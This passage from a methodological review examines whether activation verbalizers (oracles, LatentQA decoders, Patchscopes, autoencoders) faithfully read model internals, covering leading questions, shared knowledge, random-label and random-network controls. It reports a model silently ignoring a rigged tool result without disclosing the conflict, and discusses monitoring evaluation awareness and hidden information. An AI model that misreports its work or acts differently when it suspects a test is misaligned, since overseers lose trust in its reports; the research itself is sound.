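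Rewording a question can change the answer too. Li and colleagues replaced phrases such as "the official currency of" with equivalents such as "the monetary unit of". On average, scores fell by 0.044 for the LatentQA decoder and 0.014 for Patchscopes. These average drops are small, but one paraphrase of the question about where a food comes from cut performance by as much as 60 per cent.

They also put wrong answers into the question. For a fragment about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, the LatentQA decoder responded in these ways:

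- Asked for the official currency, it gave "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", which repeats the fragment.
- Asked for the monetary unit, it gave the New Zealand dollar.
- When the question tentatively suggested the forint, it rejected the suggestion and gave the dollar.
- When the question insisted that the currency must be the shekel, it answered that the currency "is indeed the Shekel".

The activations were the same each time, so the shekel came from the question, just as the names of pictures came from the facilitators. Li and colleagues noticed that the verbalizers were more likely to reject a wrong suggestion about a well-known country such as the United States than one about a less familiar country such as Ukraine. This suggests that rejecting a wrong suggestion depends partly on what the verbalizer itself has learned.

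An open question doesn't suggest an answer, but an oracle can fail it even when the activations it reads come from text that states the answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model usually recommended walking. As a positive control, Jo gave an oracle activations from the words in which the model recommended walking. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, 7 when asked what the model was recommending, and 11 when asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive.

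So an oracle may find nothing because of how the question is worded, and each wording needs its own positive control. But if the question names the options, the oracle has to pick one even when the activations contain nothing relevant. Jo therefore asked the oracle the walk-or-drive question with activations from unrelated prompts, such as ones about philosophy and recipes. It answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. An answer of "drive" about the car wash is therefore weak evidence, while "walk" is stronger evidence because the oracle rarely gives it by default.

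The order of the options can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, with the options in both orders, and measures the gap between the oracle's scores for the two words. Suppose the gap is 1.2 in favour of "evaluation" in one order and 0.4 in the other. The average, 0.8, cancels any constant preference for whichever option comes last, but not a constant preference for the word "evaluation" itself. Finding that preference would take a baseline like Jo's.

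Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand for each of their tests on secrets. They used separate prompts to choose the better one, which is fair, and reported its results. But one of the questions was "What is the secret word in this text?", which gives the oracle information that someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have, namely that there is a secret and that it is a word.

### Descriptions that nobody asked for

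Natural language autoencoders avoid most of this problem. Their verbalizers get the same prompt for every activation, so differences between descriptions, such as an unusual claim that appears for only one transcript, can't come from the analyst's question.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe such a case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. Descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, and did so before the word "vodka", the obvious cue, appeared in the message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five transcripts where the model switched to different languages, the descriptions referred to the right language well before the model wrote in it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

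The researchers then looked for a cause in the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. The idea that the user was Russian had come up unprompted, and it led to a discovery they could check in the data. If an analyst had instead asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, a "yes" would have been much weaker evidence, because the question would have contained the idea.

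An unprompted description can still repeat the input. The fixed prompt and the warm start also affect every description in ways that comparing transcripts won't reveal.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to reconstruct a text from the activation without seeing any question, and a separate model to answer questions from that text alone. A leading question can still mislead the second model, but anyone can compare its answer with the text it was given. The method does not try to avoid text inversion, because the researchers train the first model to reconstruct the input.

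### Where activations do better than the nearby text

Jakkli and colleagues also found tasks on which their oracle beat a language model that had only the words. In one, the oracle chose among four descriptions of why a model was backtracking. It scored 66 per cent, and a language model given only the same few tokens, such as ". Wait", scored 47 per cent. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. Guessing would score 25 per cent, and the language model had seen little more than the word "Wait", so it must have got a good deal of help from the options.

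The oracle also predicted neighbouring tokens in the target model's reasoning better than a language model given the same words. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.45 against 0.20 for the previous tokens and 0.38 against 0.30 for the next ones. Its larger advantage is therefore in recovering earlier text, which is text inversion. The smaller advantage is more interesting because the next tokens aren't in the text yet, but an oracle that has recovered more of the earlier text can also better guess what follows.

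In the car-wash experiment, Jo took activations from just before the model gave its recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 cases (68 per cent), compared with 17 per cent for unrelated prompts. Simple repetition of the probed words can't explain this. Eight of the probed spans contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", and the oracle still answered "walk" for five of them.

Jo concludes that these readouts aren't text recovery, which seems right for the probed words. But the oracle began as a copy of Qwen3-8B, the model that nearly always gets the car-wash question wrong. If the oracle recovered the gist of the question from the activations, it could have made the same mistake by itself. That would also explain why it answered "walk" in five of the six cases where the target model went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests instead that the target model leaned towards walking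 until late in its reasoning. Giving the oracle the question as text, with no activations, would help decide between these explanations.

Bauer and colleagues compared an oracle with a stronger baseline, Qwen3-8B reading the full text so far. Each had to explain why a model was about to backtrack. Given an activation from only the last token, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5. It matched the baseline at about 20 tokens and passed it at 50, scoring 2.10. The researchers argue that earlier tests gave oracles too few activations.

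But the oracle had extra training in answering similar questions, and the model it was compared with had none. A fairer comparison would use a model given the same training with text in place of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and found that the text-only model performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this in a footnote and say they are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. It would not be surprising if the result held up, since a copy of the target model that reads the whole text can compute the same activations. An oracle would still be useful for finding which activations hold a piece of information or for comparing models, but it would have no advantage over reading the text when monitoring a model whose text is available.

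### Training and testing against text inversion

Bauer and colleagues set two requirements for their new training questions: targetedness, meaning that the answer shouldn't be evident from the text, and solvability, meaning that it should be recoverable from the activations.

They also released AObench, a suite of 11 tests for oracles. Some are versions of Jakkli and colleagues' tasks, including missing information, backtracking and predicting numbers. The suite's most direct test for text inversion uses activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. The new oracles improved considerably on this test. It would catch an oracle that gives the same answer in 53 of 54 cases, but not necessarily one that restates a word from a line earlier, as in the check on 17 × 23. To catch that, the scoring would also have to measure whether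 the answer contains anything that a reader of the earlier text could not have supplied.

Bauer and colleagues tried using a similar swap test as part of the training reward. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others, and the researchers weren't confident that the resulting oracle was any more useful. They found it hard to get a language model to judge reliably which answers were good.

In the conference abstract of *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues ask for two standard checks in future evaluations: tasks on which text inversion can't help, and a run of the oracle with no activations. Li and colleagues propose a stronger test than either, using questions that the target model and the verbalizer answer differently when both read the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target model's answer once it has the target model's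 activations, the shared text can't be the reason. This test works only if the two models differ in knowledge, but most verbalizers begin as copies of their target.

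## Readouts that come from the verbalizer's own knowledge

Most verbalizers start as copies of their targets, so either model could have supplied a fact that appears in a readout. Li and colleagues distinguished between these two sources by teaching target models about people who don't exist.

### Facts about invented people

Li and colleagues made up 72 people and gave each a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Other language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for every person, and the researchers fine-tuned target models on these texts. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

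- In the stereotyped version, the attributes suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the same people have one another's attributes. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fictional version, the names and attributes are both inventions. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

The target model then read a single sentence, "My name is", followed by one of the names. A decoder trained on the LatentQA data received the activations and had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for". These are the scores for country of origin:

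| Version | LatentQA decoder, Llama 3 | Ordinary Llama 3 with only the sentence | LatentQA decoder, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Fictional | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the decoder scored twice as high as a model that had only the sentence. It could have done this by guessing from stereotypes, such as Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz. When the stereotypes no longer gave the right answer, the decoder's score collapsed.

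The target models trained on fictional people had learned many of the facts about them. When Li and colleagues prompted these models directly, with phrases such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", they gave the right country 86 per cent of the time. Their scores on the other attributes ranged from 50 per cent for board games to 92 per cent for music. A model without the training scored zero on all six attributes.

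### Two checks on where the answers came from

A low score doesn't show what the decoder was doing instead, so Li and colleagues marked its answers twice for the targets trained on the shuffled facts, once against what those targets had learned and once against the original stereotypes. For country of origin, the decoder scored 0.03 against the learned facts and 0.94 against the stereotypes. The gap was smaller for music (0.06 and 0.49) and board games (0.01 and 0.42), and almost absent for drinks.

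The training texts linked the name to France, but the readout was Pakistan, so the readout did not come from what the target had just learned. Pakistan could have come from the verbalizer, as Li and colleagues conclude, or from the target's older knowledge. The target also began as Llama 3 and associated the name with Pakistan before it was trained on the texts about France. Its activations may still carry that association.

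The second check avoids this problem by reversing the roles. Li and colleagues trained the decoder on the fictional facts and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on them. A decoder that reported only information from the target would score zero, but this one's scores ranged from 0.12 for country to 0.45 for food. Like the confederate who heard no questions, the target could not have been the source of the answers. The decoder evidently recovered only the name from the activations and supplied the rest from its own training.

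Some of those answers may be guesses. This experiment used an enlarged set of people with at most ten possible answers per attribute, so a decoder that had learned only the list of answers would be right about one time in ten. The score for country is barely above that, while the score for food is far above it. But even a correct guess of "braiseroast", one of the invented dishes, came from the decoder, because the target had never been exposed to the word.

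### What the linear probe leaves open

The decoder may have scored zero on the fictional facts because it failed to read the activations, or because the activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna" didn't contain Veloria. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a small classifier, on 160 people from the enlarged set of 200, all of whom the target had learned about. They then tested whether the probe could identify the attributes of the other 40. They ran the same test on a LatentQA decoder that had first been trained on the facts about the 160.

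The probe scored between 0.18 and 0.38 on the six attributes, with an average of 0.25. The decoder scored between 0.15 and 0.33, with an average of 0.24. Both scored above one in ten, so the activations probably held some of the information.

How much information the activations held is uncertain. A probe with 160 examples and 4,096 numbers in each activation could easily miss some of it. But the activations may also have held little. The target named the right sport for 97 per cent of the people it had learned about when prompted directly, while the probe found the sport only 25 per cent of the time. A model may look up a person's favourite sport only when the text calls for it, and "My name is" does not. In that case, no decoder could have done well on those activations, and the zero on the fictional facts is weak evidence about the decoder's ability to read. The fictional facts that the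 decoder reported from an untaught target are much stronger evidence, because they could not have come from that target.

Li and colleagues conclude that verbalizers may need the same training data as the models they inspect, and that success would then reflect shared knowledge more than faithful reading. Their test doesn't quite support this. The decoder had learned what foods exist in the fictional world but not which ones the 40 test people liked, so it had to get those pairings from the activations or guess them. Running the same decoder on the same 40 names, with a target that had never learned about those people, would show how often it guesses correctly. The existing experiment with an untaught target can't show this because it used names the decoder knew.

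### A re-run with activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues re-ran the experiment in response to the PersonaQA results. The original data were not public, so they built their own shuffled version with 100 invented people and 500 texts about each. They trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, then applied the oracles to copies of those models that had learned about the invented people.

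On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for an untrained copy to about 14 per cent for a fully trained oracle. With Claude Haiku 3.5 as both target and oracle, accuracy was 35 per cent, whichever mixture of training data the oracle had. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an attribute, so an oracle that always gave the same answer would score around 5 per cent. The oracles had never learned these facts, and the text contained only a name, so part of what they reported must have come from the activations.

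Karvonen and colleagues could not estimate what a perfect reader would have scored, because they had too few examples of each attribute to train a probe. The target models' knowledge was also brittle, since the models answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance when the researchers reworded these as yes-or-no questions.

The re-run shows that a verbalizer can report facts it doesn't share with its target. But an individual answer isn't trustworthy, because only 14 per cent of answers are correct.

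### How much a translator may know

A defender of verbalizers could say that the fictional version of PersonaQA is unfair in the way that a spelling test is unfair to someone who recognises an object but can't spell its name. If the word "Veloria" wasn't in a verbalizer's training data, the verbalizer may be unable to write it, however well it reads the activation.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model works in its own representational space by construction, while a different model needs extra alignment before it can use the same activations. It attributes the advantage that copies have to architecture, without supposing that models introspect. The alignment was poor when Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder on Llama 3's activations. The decoder scored 0.00 on the question about currencies, although an ordinary Ministral given the text scored 0.85. Given activations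 from a sentence about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave Japan as the dish's country of origin. Li and colleagues allow that better training might have helped, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports more success with a single decoder that reads several families of models through an adapter trained for each.

A verbalizer doesn't have to be a copy of its target, but using a different model doesn't remove the problem, because any large language model can supply from its own training that paella is Spanish.

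It is better for the verbalizer's knowledge to include the words needed for an answer but not the fact being tested. It can include that Veloria is a country, for example, but not who comes from there. The test with 40 new people comes close to this. The separation is much harder to achieve with an ordinary model in use, since nobody can remove a verbalizer's general knowledge and leave its English intact. If the verbalizer could have worked out the answer from the input text, a correct answer doesn't show that the information came from the target model's internal states.

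Shared training can also make a verbalizer worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a hidden word without saying it, then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word named it 71 per cent of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same hidden word named it 35 per cent of the time.

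Small classifiers could still find the word inside those oracles, so it had reached them even though their answers left it out. This was probably because the word's trace had been present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question, and so had never helped to answer one. When the targets were trained to refuse all questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

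### An oracle with nothing to read

The simplest way to find out what a verbalizer can contribute alone is to give it no activations. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues did this with topics that the Chinese government censors. Qwen models have learned facts about these topics but often deny them or refuse to discuss them, so an oracle might detect that the target was hiding something. But the oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen. If it says yes when asked whether the model is hiding information about organ harvesting, it may simply know about the allegations.

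The researchers asked the oracle three questions on each of three topics and counted how often it detected the censorship. They also asked the same questions of an ordinary Qwen that had read the conversation.

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen Square | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
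| Detention of Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The oracle detected censorship seven times out of nine with nothing injected and five times with real activations. The difference means little with so few questions, but the oracle didn't need the activations to detect censorship. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that the oracle's training, which included many questions about instructions and hidden information, had weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen.

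Like the trials with a silent partner, this control shows what the oracle could produce without the activations, but not whether it used them when it had them. An auditor would still be wrong to count the five detections as evidence about the target.

The same explanation may apply to a more favourable result. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations could reveal things that Qwen3-8B fails to report. They used blog posts by authors of different ages, prose from three historical periods and English essays by people with nine native languages, and removed any text that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B then guessed the age, period or native language under 32 wordings of the question, once from the text and once from an autoencoder's descriptions. For almost every wording, it was more accurate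 with the descriptions.

Bazzani and Mossing infer that the target model recognises these attributes but can't or won't state them. They may be right, but the verbalizer is also a copy of Qwen3-8B, and its warm start used summaries written by the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training on those summaries may have taught it to draw conclusions about writers that an ordinary copy doesn't volunteer. It could then recover part of an essay from the activations and infer the writer's native language itself. Testing a copy trained the same way, but with the text in place of activations, would help distinguish the two explanations.

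### The same few numbers

Shared knowledge is less of a problem with arithmetic, since general knowledge doesn't supply the answer to an unfamiliar sum. Jakkli and colleagues gave the target long expressions to evaluate without any written reasoning. Before the target answered, they asked an oracle to predict the number it would give. The oracle got activations either from the whole prompt or only from the formatting tokens just before the answer, which contain no digits.

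This is the test in which the oracle kept answering 10 or 12. It answered 10 for all four problems the researchers list. When the question was worded differently, it answered 12 for two of them and 123456789 for a third. It made up the same sort of answer even for 1 + 1.

The oracle gave the same answer even as the activations changed from problem to problem, so the 10 must have come from something other than the activations. Ten and 12 are typical of school problems, and the oracle seems to have output them by default. This doesn't settle whether it had any access to the real answers. Jakkli and colleagues note that the correct number might have ranked high among the oracle's other possible replies, which they did not check rigorously. They also don't report a probe showing that the target had computed the answer by that point.

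### Confabulation about Korean history

The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder isn't asked a question, but it still has knowledge to draw on. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran theirs on a text about Korean historical records, it generated a claim that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text contained no such reference. This is a confabulation, a confident and plausible statement that is false or has no basis in the activation, and it is the kind of mistake that someone who knew about Korean history would make. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* lists several possible causes of such details, including what the decoder has learned as a language model, poor alignment, limited training and information lost on the way.

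Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to find out which claims deserve more trust, so they had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and check each one against the input text. They found three patterns.

Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names and quotations, and even the false claims usually had some connection with the text. But a broad claim is easier to guess correctly, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the verbalizer read it from the activation.

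The researchers generated descriptions of the activations of the last ten tokens in each text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Checking for recurrence helps screen out accidents of word choice, which differ from one description to the next. It helps less with a mistaken assumption, because neighbouring activations carry much of the same context. If that context leads the verbalizer to mention the royal annals once, it will probably do so again.

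The third pattern, described above, is that deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too unreliable to check single claims. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. A claim that names the wrong king from the right dynasty evidently still helps the reconstruction because it narrows the subject to that dynasty.

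Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well the reconstructor of a released autoencoder could be used to check facts. The reconstructor turned rival descriptions back into activations, and the test selected the description whose activation was closer to the real one. It selected the right description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternative was a fluent rewrite of the right description with one claim made false, it selected the original only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is barely distinguishable from chance. Denamganaï counted the verbalizer's original description as true, though it may have contained errors of its own. A human reader is worse placed than the reconstructor in this test because the reader has no real activation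 to compare with.

### Claims about thinking

All of these checks concern claims about the input, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say. Anyone can look up whether a text mentions a king, but a claim like "the model suspects a test" can't be checked in the same way because nobody has a transcript of what the target model was thinking. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, the activation and the whole process, such as what the model plans. Only the first kind can be checked against the conversation, but people who monitor AI systems mostly care about the plans.

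A verbalizer that describes the input accurately may not be as reliable on everything else, because the two kinds of claim can have different sources. A verbalizer could recover the topic of a text accurately and add "the model suspects a test" because it has learned that this often goes with such texts. Its accuracy on topics would then be no evidence that the claim about suspicion is true.

A false claim about the input also doesn't prove that the verbalizer made it up. Opus 4.6 may well have represented the royal annals while reading about Korean records, since the text was likely to mention them next. A fact-checker would rightly reject the claim that the text referred to them, but the verbalizer might have been reporting something real about the target and wrongly attributing it to the text.

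Training against confabulation runs into the same difficulty. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, could verify, and a penalty for claims it could show to be false. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vaguer. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward wrote of a "likely university setting". When they limited the reward to a short final phase of training, accuracy rose substantially with little increase in vagueness.

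Under the judge's instructions, claims about the target model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing", because the judge can't check them. The reward therefore doesn't directly train the verbalizer to be more truthful about the target's thinking. But readers might trust those claims more if they find the rest of the description more accurate than before.

Claims about a model's thinking need evidence from outside the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and required it to use a tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the sum beforehand and relied on that result. The researchers then used an attribution graph, a map of how internal features contribute to an output, which does not depend on the verbalizer. The graph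 also showed the model drawing on an answer it had computed before calling the tool.

Changing the target's behaviour can also provide outside evidence, but it may not settle what a state is. Šekrst and Geld discuss the experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and accept that the altered state affects the model's choice of numbers. They point out that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to produce certain numbers, and that the same intervention would work in all three cases.

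## Readouts produced by the decoding method or the scoring rule

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a target model can tell honest customers from dishonest ones. The analyst trains a small classifier on 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and it labels all 1,000 correctly. It would almost certainly have done the same with random numbers in place of the activations, or with labels assigned by coin toss. When each activation contains more numbers than there are examples, a weighted sum of those numbers can fit practically any set of labels.

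Testing on new examples exposes this, because the classifier's accuracy on coin-toss labels drops to about half. But the problem returns if the analyst tries every layer and reports only the best one. Random guessing gets at least 15 of 20 new examples right about 2.1 per cent of the time. If there are 32 layers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does this well is 1 − 0.979³², or about 49 per cent.

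In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown. Méloux and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the analysis did not correct for the number of tests it involved. They got similar false results from BERT, a small language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones.

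### Random labels

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help when a decoder succeeds by a shortcut that also works on new examples. In language tasks, one such shortcut is memorising the label for each word. A probe, or small classifier, might label "dog" as a noun because the activation represents grammar, or because the activation identifies the word and the probe learned its label in training.

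Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could do by memorising. They drew a random part of speech for every word in the vocabulary. "Dog" might become an adverb and "run" a preposition, and each word kept its random label wherever it appeared. The only way to learn these labels is to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang trained the same type of probe on the real labels and on the random ones, and called the difference in accuracy its selectivity:

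selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

They used activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums only | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

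All three probes score about equally well on the real labels. But the network with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is much weaker evidence that the activations represent grammar.

The control can also change which layer looks best. With the simplest probe, ELMo's second layer scored 96.6 per cent on real labels, slightly lower than the first, but had higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps with both the real and control tasks. A network whose context layers had never been trained had a selectivity of only 20.6, but it scored 96.3 per cent on the real labels, so accuracy alone might suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about grammar.

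Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that random labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal decoder just memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a related problem with a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it would be the least selective probe tested, although the study's other evidence suggested the opposite.

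This matters for verbalizers because they are whole language models and can learn almost any labels. Low selectivity would show that a verbalizer could have succeeded by memorising, but not that it did.

A control task is most useful when it preserves the shortcut that researchers worry about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation came. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1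 is perfect.

When building their natural language autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar comparison, but only to choose how strongly to feed the activation into the verbalizer. They trained the verbalizer at several strengths, with correct summaries and with randomised ones, and picked the strength with the largest gap in final training loss between the two. With randomised summaries, a verbalizer can still learn how summaries are usually worded, so the gap is a rough measure of what it gains from the activation. The same comparison would be worth reporting for finished verbalizers.

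### Random networks

Researchers can use random labels to test the decoder. To test whether a result depends on anything the target model learned, they can replace its weights with random numbers and rerun the whole analysis.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with sparse autoencoders, which are decoders that break each activation into a few active features from a long list. Another language model then describes each feature based on the texts where it is most active. To score a description, researchers mark words in other passages and ask a language model to use it to tell which passages have the right words marked.

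Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of each. They scored 100 features per autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In another control, they kept the trained weights but replaced every input word with fresh noise, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

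These results make sense if most of the features respond to single words. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, and a sparse autoencoder can pick those numbers out. The noise control removes that consistency. A language model described one feature from a randomised network as "Adjectives describing size, or nouns representing concepts or objects" that are described by their size, but the active word in all three of the feature's top examples was "small". The general concept of size could easily have come from the language model.

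The scores of trained and randomised models didn't overlap everywhere. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models but not in randomised ones. They cite an earlier study of models trained on chess games, which found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They say explicitly that sparse autoencoders may well capture things that only a trained model has, but they object to treating a high average score as evidence of this.

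Méloux and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical test. An analyst runs the same method on the trained network and on *B* random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. If none match it, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

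Méloux and colleagues applied the test to probes on BERT, using 100 randomised copies. When the task was to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative, probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, because much of it is already available from the words' initial lists of numbers, before the network processes them.

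The equivalent test for a verbalizer would be to randomise the target model's weights and train a verbalizer on the resulting activations. The verbalizer would start from a normal language model so that it could still write English. It might learn to recover words from the activations and answer from its own knowledge. If it matched an ordinary verbalizer on a benchmark, that benchmark would not measure what the target model had learned. This check would be useful for tests like the one about currencies and athletes, where a model given only the text had already matched the LatentQA decoder.

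A more practical objection is that interpretability methods should be judged by whether they are useful. Méloux and colleagues reply that a test of usefulness can also give false positives if it has no random baseline. Their reply is good when the evidence is a benchmark score, but weaker when a readout leads to something people can check independently, such as the mistranslated training examples that explained why Opus 4.6 was replying in Russian.

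### Supplying the earlier words

Researchers who try to turn brain activity into text have run into a related problem. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In EEG-to-text research, a person reads a sentence while wearing the electrodes, and researchers use a language model to try to reproduce the sentence from the recording.

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, which means they predict each word after receiving the correct words before it. Suppose the sentence is "The film won three awards at the Cannes festival." By the last step, the model has received "The film won three awards at the Cannes" and can predict "festival" with little help from a brain recording. If it gets an earlier word wrong, the correct word replaces it before the next step, so mistakes never accumulate.

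Teacher forcing gives a model the correct previous words as it predicts each next one, which is sensible in training but makes for a poor test. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier studies had often left it on during evaluation, which inflated their scores. Those studies had also not tested their models on noise. When Jo and colleagues did, the models could score about as well as they did on real EEG recordings.

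The equivalent in a facilitated communication test would be for someone who knew the answer to type every letter except the last, then credit the client with completing the word. The client could score highly by knowing how to spell the word, without knowing the answer to the question.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, report that EEG-to-text models generally still rely on teacher forcing in evaluation and produce nothing meaningful without it. They attribute this partly to existing datasets, which don't account for how unstable EEG signals are, and have assembled a new one using a 128-channel cap. Practical systems for people with severe paralysis currently use electrodes implanted inside the skull. The noise result showed that the earlier scores were not evidence of decoding, but it left open whether a better decoder could recover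 language from EEG.

Verbalizers that learn from prepared answers or summaries also train with teacher forcing, so a low training loss may depend heavily on the earlier words in the prepared text. A verbalizer doesn't get those words when it writes the whole answer itself, as in most of the tests described so far. It can still get them in evaluations that measure the probability it assigns to a reference answer, so these evaluations should repeat the measurement with activations from unrelated texts.

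### Counting any correct answer from 32 attempts

Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into an ordinary prompt, looked better than the LatentQA decoder on two of the questions about invented people. For the shuffled facts, which don't fit the stereotypes that people's names suggest, Li and colleagues found that Patchscopes gave the right sport 24 per cent of the time and the right board game 27 per cent, compared with 8 and 1 per cent for the LatentQA decoder.

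But the two methods were not scored in the same way. The LatentQA decoder gave one answer. With Patchscopes, researchers insert the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn, which gives 32 answers for Llama 3, and the usual rule counts the question as correct if any of them contains the right word. If each answer has probability *q* of containing it by luck, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

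1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* at 1 per cent and *n* at 32, this is 27.5 per cent. There are a limited number of popular sports and board games, so a model that keeps naming them will sometimes name the right one.

Li and colleagues checked this by asking an ordinary Llama 3 the same question 32 times, giving it the text but no activations, and scored its answers by the same rule. In a more direct comparison, they scored Patchscopes against the shuffled facts when the target model had learned the stereotyped facts instead.

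| Attribute | Patchscopes, target taught the shuffled facts | Patchscopes, target taught the stereotyped facts | 32 answers from the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Food | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Music | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Sport | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Board game | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The last column is somewhat lower than the first, which Li and colleagues attribute to the ordinary model's wordier answers. The middle column leaves very little room to claim the difference as a small real effect of Patchscopes, because the scores are almost the same when the target has never learned the facts being tested.

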